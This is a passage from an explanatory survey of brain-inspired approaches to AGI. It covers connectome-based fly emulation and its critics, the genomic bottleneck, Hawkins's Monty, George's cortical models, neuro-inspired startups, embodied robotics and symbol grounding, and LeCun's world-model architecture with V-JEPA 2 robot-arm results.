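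Eon lists other limits. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups, whereas the virtual fly uses a handful. Hunger, hormones, mating and past experience all change how a real fly reacts to the same stimulus, but the simulation largely leaves them out. The company also says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

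The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objects that a body with ready-made walking routines hides the brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers turn it into a well-coordinated step anyway. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible action at each moment. Shiu accepts part of the criticism. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

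### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a lifelike walk can prove little. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body.

They built a network from the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and left its connections as they were. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how these were changing. The team mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else. An artificial neural network called a decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the legs moved like those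 of real flies.

The sphinx walked very realistically. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The network produced some useful activity, which the decoder learned to turn into steps. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about worms or flies from the model.

A test is informative only if a faithful copy is more likely to pass it than an unfaithful one. The sphinx is about as unfaithful as a model can be, yet it passes, so a realistic walk is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. In a more playful example from September 2026, developers used a new map of a male fly's nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, to play the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Flies did not evolve to play Doom, so people must have invented the links between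 the game and the neurons.

An obvious control is to keep the body, the decoder and the training the same, but shuffle the connections in the brain. If the fly walks just as well, the wiring contributed nothing. Brunton and colleagues expect a random network to do as well as the worm's, but they had not tested this in the version *eLife* published in August 2026, and a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real biological rhythm, and that the method might fail for something less repetitive, such as navigating by sight. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that a random network might make Eon's fly walk too, but Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to check.

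The sphinx does not copy Eon's fly exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand, with no decoder that reads the whole brain. The sphinx also does not undermine the 2024 brain model, which passed tests on particular neurons and had no body that could have masked its errors.

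The builders of the visual model that Eon borrowed have already run something close to the right control. When they altered the model's connections, or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, it became much worse at reproducing what living neurons do, so the wiring matters in at least that circuit. To show that a whole brain model is faithful, researchers would also have to compare its internal activity with a living animal's in situations that they did not use to build it. For example, they could silence the same neuron in both and see whether both change in the same way.

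### Could emulation arrive in time?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing emulation of a mouse brain could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and one of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. His budget for the human brain also depends on prices falling, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

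Many AI researchers expect AGI well before the late 2040s. If they are right, emulation will come too late to be the route to it. More money would help, but only up to a point, because brain tissue takes time to preserve, swell, stain and photograph, and dozens of steps have to succeed in sequence. Schons therefore doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up tracing neurons. And an AI that could solve all the remaining problems in neuroscience might already be an AGI, in which case emulation would come after AGI.

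An emulation would also need to learn, but most current models keep their synapses fixed or let them change only in simple ways. A human emulation with fixed synapses might hold a conversation, but it could not form lasting memories, so it would fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Researchers can photograph a synapse in detail only once, after death, so it is very hard to find out how synapses change over days.

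The counterargument is that the field is tiny and has had little opportunity to make progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past twenty years, a small fraction of what companies now spend on AI. The estimated cost of a mouse connectome has fallen from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions or less in about three years. An emulation built to reach AGI also wouldn't need to preserve anyone's memories or personality, so researchers could combine data from many brains. Forecasts of AGI may also be wrong. If LLMs stall on some ability that people have, emulation would still offer a route that doesn't require anyone to work out what is missing.

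The doubters have the better argument about timing on present evidence, since no one has yet produced a validated emulation of even a worm. But brain maps could be useful long before anyone emulates a human brain, because some researchers want them mainly to discover how brains learn.

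## Borrowing the brain's learning methods

Researchers may be able to work out how brains learn without a complete map of one. Many think a brain grows from a fairly compact set of rules for building and adjusting a network, and that engineers could find those rules and run them on a computer without copying anyone's wiring. The main evidence that the rules are compact is the size of the human genome.

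### The genomic bottleneck

According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the human genome has about 3.2 billion letters and roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits of information:

3.2 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

These instructions have to build the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Yet a human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list that gave only the destination of each connection would need

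10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460,000 gigabytes

That is almost 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the list would be longer if it included the strength of each connection. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in his 2019 critique of pure learning. The worm *C. elegans* has no such bottleneck, because its genome of about 100 million letters could easily list its 7,000 or so synapses.

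Most of a person's wiring must therefore come from rules that the growing body applies over and over, from chance, and from experience. Those rules may still be hard to find. The genome's 0.8 gigabytes would fill more than a thousand novels as plain text, and even a short program can be hard to guess. Engineers also already have a compact way to produce a very large network, since the code that defines and trains an LLM is tiny compared with the resulting weights. The genome's small size is therefore not a reason to prefer the brain's rules over others.

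The cortex also looks repetitive. The American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of one small circuit, the cortical column, copied many times with variations. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, which Dileep George wrote with two colleagues at the AI company Vicarious, treats this uniformity as a sign that general intelligence depends on a common set of principles. Mammals gained new abilities largely by growing more cortex, and there was relatively little time for a new circuit to evolve for each ability.

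### Two lessons from a small genome

Zador argues that most of the learning behind animal behavior happened through evolution. A spider hatches ready to hunt and a foal walks within hours, so neither can have learned its skill from much experience. The genome must carry wiring rules that give a newborn working circuits and a readiness to learn certain things quickly. Zador thinks the genome's limited size may even help, because a genome too small to store every particular solution has to store general ones. On this view, an engineer who copied only the brain's way of adjusting synapses would miss most of what makes animals learn fast.

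Researchers have tried a genomic bottleneck in software by training a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses two simple tasks, parity (working out whether a count is odd or even) and DMS, to compare this method with training the large network directly. The generated networks performed as well, and their weights were far more compressible. So a small code can produce a capable network, at least on tasks this simple, but the experiment doesn't show what the brain's own code contains.

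Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. At birth these parts contain a learning method and a rough layout but no useful knowledge, much like an LLM before training. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is a steering system that evolution built in. It runs reflexes, produces drives such as hunger, and sends the learning part signals that indicate what is going well or badly.

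Byrnes thinks that a baby is born with no model of English, but that its steering system may flag human speech as a sound worth attending to. The baby's cortex then learns the language with the same general method that it uses to learn about faces or furniture. An engineer would need to copy that method, connect the parts in roughly the right way, and supply some steering signals. The engineer could leave many of our drives, including most of our social instincts, out of an AGI, although Byrnes thinks they matter a great deal for making one safe.

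Zador's animal examples fit both views. A spider has no cortex, and a foal's first steps depend heavily on its spinal cord and brainstem, which Byrnes agrees are mostly innate. A better test is whether the cortex's own abilities are built in. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. Cells in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do, but they were arranged less neatly. This fits a general learning method whose results depend on its input, though the less orderly arrangement suggests that the cortex also has some local structure of its own.

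The matter is hard to settle by studying people. Byrnes points out that experiments mostly reveal what adults have learned and what infants do innately. Neither kind of experiment isolates the learning method, which is what an AI engineer most wants.

### Hawkins and the voting columns

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposed the Thousand Brains theory, in which each cortical column learns complete models of objects by itself, even though it senses only a small patch of the world at any moment. It does this by tracking where its patch is on the object, using the object's own coordinate system, called a reference frame. A mug's handle, for example, keeps the same position in the mug's frame wherever the mug is standing. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, describes the proposed anatomy, in which cells in a deep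 layer of the cortex track the location and cells in a middle layer represent the feature found there.

Hawkins and his colleagues at the Thousand Brains Project in California have turned the theory into a program called Monty. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, explain how it learns and recognises an object:

1. A simulated camera looks at a small patch of the object. It reports the patch's location, the direction the surface faces, how the surface curves, and its colour.
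2. During learning, a module that plays the part of a column stores these features at that location in the object's reference frame. A single look is enough to store a point.
3. To recognise an object later, the module lists hypotheses. Each one combines an object, an orientation *R*, and a location *ℓ* on that object where the camera might be looking.
4. The camera's view shifts by *d*, a distance in some direction. Every hypothesis updates its location to match: *ℓ* ← *ℓ* + *R*⁻¹*d*. Here *R*⁻¹ converts the movement from the room's coordinates to the object's.
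5. The module compares what the camera now senses with what it stored near the new location. A good match adds evidence for the hypothesis. A surface facing the wrong way takes evidence away, but a wrong colour does not.
6. The camera keeps moving until one hypothesis is well ahead or time runs out.

When Monty has several modules, they also vote. For example, one module might sense the rim of a mug through one fingertip while another senses the handle through a second. Before sending a hypothesis, each module shifts it by the distance between the two fingertips, so the vote helps only if the modules agree on where the mug is and how it is turned, as well as that it is a mug. Voting let Monty reach an answer in far fewer steps with about the same accuracy.

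Monty can also choose where to look. If its two best guesses are a mug and a soup can, it moves to where the mug's handle would be. Adding this strategy to a version that already followed edges and curves raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 household objects, each of which it had studied in 14 orientations.

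| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learned quickly. After one view of each of the 77 objects, it correctly named about 50% of them in new orientations, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A vision transformer, an image-recognition network related to LLMs, scored about 30% when trained from scratch on the same views, even after 75 passes through them. Monty reached 88% after eight views. When it learned the objects one after another, its accuracy fell only slightly, while a transformer overwrote much of what it had learned earlier.

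The transformer trained from scratch is a weak comparison, because such networks usually need a great deal of data. Another transformer, already trained on 14 million images, named the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation. Training Monty took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training this second transformer, but that figure includes all the earlier training, which taught the transformer to recognise thousands of other things.

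Monty's main advantage is probably its built-in three-dimensional geometry. It doesn't have to learn that a turned mug is still the same mug, because step 4 accounts for rotation. During training it also received each object's name and true orientation. The results are therefore good evidence that well-chosen assumptions speed up learning about solid objects. They are much weaker evidence that columns in the brain work this way, and Leadholm and colleagues say they were not aiming for biological realism in the details.

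Hawkins's theory holds that the cortex uses reference frames for everything people know, including mathematics and ideas about society. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a design paper, calls Monty "a simple, first-generation implementation" and says the same principles should work at any level of abstraction. In the 2025 tests, Monty did not handle moving objects, objects made of other objects, or tasks in which it had to change its surroundings. Nobody has shown that such a system can learn a language.

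Goria's work, published in November 2026, deals with one of these gaps. He extended Monty to solid objects in flight and tested it on four simulated boxes with identical surfaces and different hidden weights. The boxes look and feel the same, but the program could tell them apart after watching a few throws. It could also discover without labels that one surface belonged to several different objects. Goria wrote the laws of motion into the program, and it learned only how each object's mass was distributed. The progress therefore came from adding another correct assumption, and the result doesn't show whether a column could have learned the physics from experience.

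### George and the right assumptions

Dileep George worked on an earlier theory of the cortex at Numenta, a company Hawkins co-founded. George now looks to the brain for built-in assumptions strong enough to make learning fast but general enough to cover everything people are good at. He does not expect every brain circuit to help. A frog's circuit for catching flies may contain only tricks for that task, just as a chip designed for one job may reveal little about computing in general.

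In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George and his co-authors use a method they call triangulation to decide which features to borrow. They look for features that exist in the brain, match something about how the world is organised, and make learning or inference more efficient in a computer model.

Their vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network, shows how the method works. The visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in partly separate streams. Shape and surface can also vary independently in the world, since a cup can be red, striped or made of glass. A model that represents the two separately has less to learn. With 100 shapes and 100 surfaces, it has to learn 200 parts instead of 10,000 combinations.

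George's team treated other features in the same way. Cells that respond to outlines have sideways connections to one another, which fits the tendency of real outlines to continue smoothly. The brain also has many connections that run backwards, from later stages of vision to earlier ones. In the model, these help with explaining away, which means that once a letter in front accounts for a line in the image, the line no longer has to be part of the letter behind it. A single trained network can then recognise an object, separate it from its background, or trace its outline.

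In 2017 George and his colleagues at Vicarious used the model on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It solved about two-thirds of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles. Security researchers at the time considered a scheme broken if a program could solve 1%. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, the model beat the best neural networks of the time with about 300 times less training data. The result was impressive, though the problem was narrow. General-purpose models trained on vastly more data have since learned to read distorted text too, and can do many other things that George's model could not.

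### Is building easier than understanding?

Byrnes argues that building brain-inspired AGI should be much easier than understanding the brain. A circuit may consist of thousands of interacting molecules, but if it does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same, ignoring everything else about the cells. Byrnes cites the economist Robin Hanson, who made a similar point about artificial ears. They let deaf people hear without simulating all the tissue in a natural ear, because only a small part of what happens there carries the signal.

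Byrnes predicts that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a tiny worm. Suppose one of the worm's neurons releases a molecule that slightly changes how the worm twitches. This might help it hide from predators in a certain light, or the molecule might be a waste product. Anyone trying to understand the whole worm has to find out which, and there could be millions of such questions, all of which engineers can ignore if they only want a machine that can learn languages and write programs. A reader objected that Byrnes was holding the worm to a much stricter standard than the human, and he agreed that the human brain is far harder to understand when both are held to the same standard. His point still holds for engineers, because they can choose to learn only the main principles.

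Nobody knows which details of the brain engineers can ignore. Artificial neurons descend from a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. Most artificial networks also have far fewer kinds of neuron than the brain. George and his co-authors concede that it is "not clear" which findings about the brain matter, since some may reflect only what it is made of or a shortage of hardware.

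Artificial ears are also an easier case than the cortex. Their designers already knew that the inner ear separates sound into frequencies, so they had a specification to meet, but researchers have no agreed specification for a cortical column. Byrnes would reply that they can assemble one from neuroscience, psychology, evolution and machine learning together, and George's triangulation is one way to try. But researchers can easily think of a purpose for a feature after finding it in the brain. A more convincing test is to remove the feature from a working model and see whether the model then needs more data. Even that test could mislead if the model is small and the feature matters only at large scale. Byrnes, for example, thinks human intelligence needs a very large number of columns.

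### The newest bets

George now leads one of the largest attempts to answer these questions. In February 2026 he left Google DeepMind to become head of AI at the Astera Institute, which has committed more than $1 billion to the work over the coming decade. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder and chief executive, says in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that investors have concentrated on making one kind of network larger and have left promising alternatives unexplored. He still expects the usual approach to go on producing remarkable results.

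Astera believes neuroscientists and AI engineers will make faster progress if they work side by side. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao leads a team that studies how the brain produces perception and thought, while George's team tries to build systems that plan far ahead and keep learning from experience. Astera plans to measure progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI. It has published its research questions, but its descriptions of the programme include no results yet.

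Flourish, a New York company that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded in 2025, is betting on energy efficiency and continual learning. It has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, and about a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Reardon told Wired, in *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* (2026), that he wants to build an artificial brain "that runs on 50 watts or less". The trade site i-SCOOP gives the target as 20 to 50 watts. A single LLM training chip draws more than 600 watts.

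Like Hawkins, Flourish's researchers are focusing on cortical columns, which they plan to study with electron microscopes in the company's own laboratory. Wired reports that the founders have not yet worked out how to match the brain. They reportedly expect a breakthrough within five years and want to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices before then. i-SCOOP says Flourish has already built a prototype with a memory inspired by the hippocampus, which helps the brain form new memories. A prototype that keeps learning is a start, but Monty already does this for household objects. The harder test is whether Flourish's version works across the range of tasks that LLMs can handle.

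In The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Reardon argues that AI uses thousands of times more energy than the brain because of how engineers structure the models, not because of the hardware. The comparison is partly unfair, because it compares the power needed to train a model with the power one brain uses, and a company can run many copies of a model after training it once. Byrnes estimates that a machine could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. At 20 watts for a brain, that would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If Flourish succeeds, it could make AI much cheaper and let it run on a phone, even if others reach AGI first with less efficient machines.

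Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory also founded in 2025, follows the brain less closely. Its founders see the brain as the minimum a learning machine can achieve and hope to go well beyond it. They want to train AI with much less data and computing power. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. The company has no product on sale.

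Co-founder Asher Spector gives a commercial reason for the work. He expects demand for AI to grow faster than the supply of chips and data. The company is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Spector says that even 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That part of the plan could succeed without any discovery about how brains learn.

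## Giving machines a body and a childhood

Any learning method needs experience. People get theirs through a body that moves around, feels the results of its own actions, and grows up among other people. Advocates of embodied AI think this is the most important thing to copy from people. Turing thought his child machine could do without most of it, but later researchers have argued that it is fundamental.

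### Brooks and layered robots

In the 1980s, much AI research consisted of writing programs that reasoned with symbolic statements, such as "a person can sit on a chair." Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the programmers had already done the hard part. A robot's camera records patches of light and shade, and the robot has to find the chair in them before it can reason about sitting down.

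Brooks also appealed to evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and animals with backbones about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard problems, and that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can do both well. He therefore argued that engineers should build complete but simple creatures first, and add abilities one at a time.

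How long evolution took to produce something is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to engineer. Evolution never produced a radio, but engineers built one within about ten years of the discovery of radio waves. But Brooks's practical advice doesn't depend on evolution's timeline, and he tested it on real robots.

His design, the subsumption architecture, stacks layers of control on top of one another. Each layer links sensors to motors, and a higher layer can override parts of a lower one. One of his first robots, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers:

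1. *Avoid.* Allen treats every obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction. If something is straight ahead, it stops.
2. *Wander.* About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. Allen combines it with the pushes from obstacles, so it strolls around without hitting anything.
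3. *Explore.* This layer looks for open space in the distance and steers towards it. It measures how far Allen has actually moved, so it can correct the course after a detour around an obstacle.

With only the first layer, Allen sits still in the middle of a room until someone approaches, and then scurries away. It takes new sonar readings instead of keeping a map, which could go out of date when someone moves a chair. If the exploring layer makes a mistake, the avoiding layer still prevents a crash. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

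Rodney Brooks's robot Allen can only respond to what its sensors can reach. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that much of what people do depends on concepts and on things that are not in front of them. Buying a birthday present, for example, means thinking about a day that hasn't come yet. Brooks did not rule out internal models. A later history of his paper *Intelligence without Representation*, published under the same title, quotes him as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected traditional symbolic representations and explicit representations of goals. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he added that the design of ordinary computers had pushed AI researchers towards a model of thought quite unlike intelligence in living things.

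*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real surroundings. It argues that operating systems and databases are real surroundings too, and that experiments there cost much less than experiments with robots. LLM agents now write and run programs in these surroundings and observe the results, so they have part of what Brooks wanted without having a body.

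### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a different objection to symbol programs in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a cup. Harnad thought that a program which manipulates symbols according to their shapes is in the same position. Its output may make sense to us, but only because we already know what the words stand for. The program lacks grounding, the link between a word and the thing it stands for.

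Harnad's solution builds meaning up from the senses. A learner first forms something like a copy of what its senses receive, which is enough to judge whether two animals look alike. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from everything else, which Harnad proposed doing with a neural network. The word "horse" becomes the name of that category. A learner who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn what a zebra is from a description, without having seen one.

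Because words can be combined like this, a learner may need direct experience of relatively few things. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) drew dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps define. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by definition alone. This set must include a word from every circle of definitions, because a reader can't learn the words in a circle without already knowing at least one of them. The set came to about 1% of the dictionary.

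Harnad's argument therefore mainly supports giving machines senses. A camera and a microphone might ground most of that 1%, though words such as "heavy" or "push" may need something closer to a body. He was also writing about hand-coded symbols, long before anyone could test what a network learns from billions of pages of text.

### Lessons from babies

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), psychologist Linda Smith and computer scientist Michael Gasser drew advice for AI from research on infants. They recommended that a machine use several senses at once, develop in stages, have a physical body, explore, live among people, and learn a language.

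In one of their examples, babies who see a toy inside a clear box often reach straight for it and bump into the wall, even if there is an opening at the side. Babies who had played with clear containers at home did much better. When a baby handles a clear container, it feels a surface it can barely see, so it can use each sense to correct the other without a teacher.

In another experiment, researchers tied a ribbon from a young baby's ankle to a mobile above the crib. The babies soon noticed that kicking made the mobile move, and they kicked more. Nobody had set them this task or offered a reward. Smith and Gasser think such exploration lets babies discover problems as well as solutions.

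Children can also use the physical world to help them remember. An experimenter repeatedly shows a toddler one toy on the left and another on the right, then hides both. When the experimenter looks to the left and says a new name, the toddler links the name to the toy that used to be there, apparently using the place to connect the two.

The order of development matters too, because each new skill changes what a baby experiences. A baby who learns to crawl can see objects from many sides and find out what is behind the sofa. An LLM in pretraining gets the same kind of data throughout, and its actions don't affect what data comes next.

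These experiments are good evidence about how babies learn, but they don't show that a different learner would need the same help, and Smith and Gasser did not build a machine to test this. Several of their lessons could also work in a simulated world, where the machine would have a childhood but only a virtual body.

### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to measure progress on the skills Brooks considered basic. Its 27 authors included Hawkins, Tsao and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Turing's imitation game tests only conversation. In the paper's embodied Turing test, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, has to behave so much like the living one that nobody can tell them apart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel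 to jump through trees.

Zador and his co-authors chose animals because of an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought it works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. Zador's team concludes that matching those older skills would be most of the work of building general AI, with a much smaller step left to reach human intelligence.

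Almost all animals move around and act on their surroundings with a purpose. They also cope with situations they have never met, whereas a self-driving car might brake for an empty plastic bag because it has no concept of a bag. And they do all this using very little energy.

Starting with animals is also more practical, because neuroscientists have much better data on the brains and behaviour of worms, flies, fish and mice than on those of people. Engineers could work up through these species to primates, comparing each artificial animal with detailed films of the real one. Zador and his co-authors think that adapting a successful model to another species, perhaps even to humans, may be straightforward.

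Since 2023, LLMs have become very good at abstract reasoning, while robots still struggle with many everyday physical tasks. So machines can acquire at least part of the "new trick" before the old skills. The old skills might still make abstract thought more reliable, but no artificial animal is advanced enough to test this.

The pass mark is also awkward, because an artificial squirrel that jumped better than any real one would fail. And a network can produce lifelike movement without reproducing the animal's own brain, as the simulated fly with a worm's brain did, so judges would have to test the artificial animal in situations its builders had not prepared for.

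### LeCun's architecture

LeCun had published his own plan a year earlier, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when self-driving systems need vast numbers of examples and still drive worse. He answers that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of the teenager's own actions. A learner who can foresee a skid doesn't have to crash to learn not to take a bend too fast.

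The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their heads. It is now so popular that its meaning has blurred. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. LeCun at least describes what his model would connect to:

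| Part | What it does | LeCun's rough counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task at hand | Areas of the prefrontal cortex that control attention |
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from the sensors | Sensory areas of the cortex |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what could happen next | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
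| Intrinsic cost | Measures discomfort, such as pain or hunger, by fixed rules | Reward structures, including the amygdala |
| Critic | Learns to predict future discomfort | Prefrontal areas that predict reward |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Hippocampus |
| Actor | Proposes actions and chooses among them | Premotor cortex |

(Meta counts six modules, because it treats the intrinsic cost and the critic as two halves of one.)

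Suppose that a car built this way approaches a bend. The configurator prepares the other parts for driving, and perception estimates the car's speed and the shape of the road. The actor proposes a series of actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, such as keeping the same speed. Starting from the present state *s*₁, the world model predicts each later state from the one before:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The cost modules add up the discomfort *C* of the predicted states:

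total cost = *C*(*s*₂) + *C*(*s*₃) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ)

A predicted skid raises the total, so the actor adjusts its plan until it finds one with a lower total, such as braking early. Every part is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total. The car carries out only the first action and then plans again from new sensor data.

The intrinsic cost has much the same function as the innate steering system in Byrnes's account of the brain. LeCun thinks the design of the intrinsic cost would determine the nature of the machine's behaviour, since engineers could use it to build in drives such as curiosity or concern for people nearby.

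LeCun says he did not specifically design the system as a model of the brain, and he calls the comparisons in the table speculative. He copies the general organisation of an animal's mind and the way babies seem to pick up physics by watching. Smith and Gasser describe babies as learning largely by doing, whereas LeCun wants a machine to learn as much as it can by observation, because mistakes in the real world are expensive and dangerous.

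Much of the plan is still unresolved. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part, because he doesn't know how it would break a complicated task into smaller goals. He also argues that making LLMs larger will not be enough, because their method suits words much better than video and because they can hardly reason or search for a good plan. The second criticism was fair in 2022 but no longer describes LLMs that have learned to solve long problems by reinforcement learning.

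### Predicting features instead of pixels

The world model is the hardest part to train. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next fragment of text because its vocabulary is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that must produce a single frame usually blends the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blurry mix of the two outcomes.

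Most of the detail in a frame is also irrelevant. A driver needs to know what the other cars will do but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will move. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next part of the video. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the part of the video that the model can see, *x*, into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ. These numbers are its features, and they might capture the position and speed of a car.
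2. An encoder also turns the hidden part, *y*, into features *s*ᵧ.
3. A predictor estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ. It can use an extra variable, *z*, for what *x* leaves open, such as whether the car will turn left or right at a fork.
4. Training reduces the distance *D* between the estimate and the true features:

error = *D*(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*))

An encoder can leave out whatever is too hard to predict, such as the leaves. But it could also give every video the same features, and then the predictor would always be right and the model would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, he requires the features to keep as much information about the video as possible and *z* to carry as little as possible.

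LeCun hopes to stack JEPAs so that higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. A high-level model can predict that the cook will mix flour, milk and eggs and then fry the batter. Only a low-level model would try to predict the exact path of the cook's hands, and it could do so only a moment or two ahead.

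### V-JEPA 2 and its robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta, including LeCun, tested the approach on a large scale. Their model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden patches. To prevent collapse, the target features came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly followed those of the first. After this stage, the model predicted what people in cooking videos would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the correct action about 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for the previous best system.

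The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's movements and camera footage, but no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded. The training data therefore contained about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot recordings.

To use the arm, the researchers give the model a photograph of the result they want. The model predicts the features that each of 800 possible movements would lead to and compares them with the features of the photograph. It repeats this ten times, focusing on movements similar to the best ones so far. Then the arm makes the chosen movement, and the cycle starts again. Planning one movement takes 16 seconds.

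The team tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
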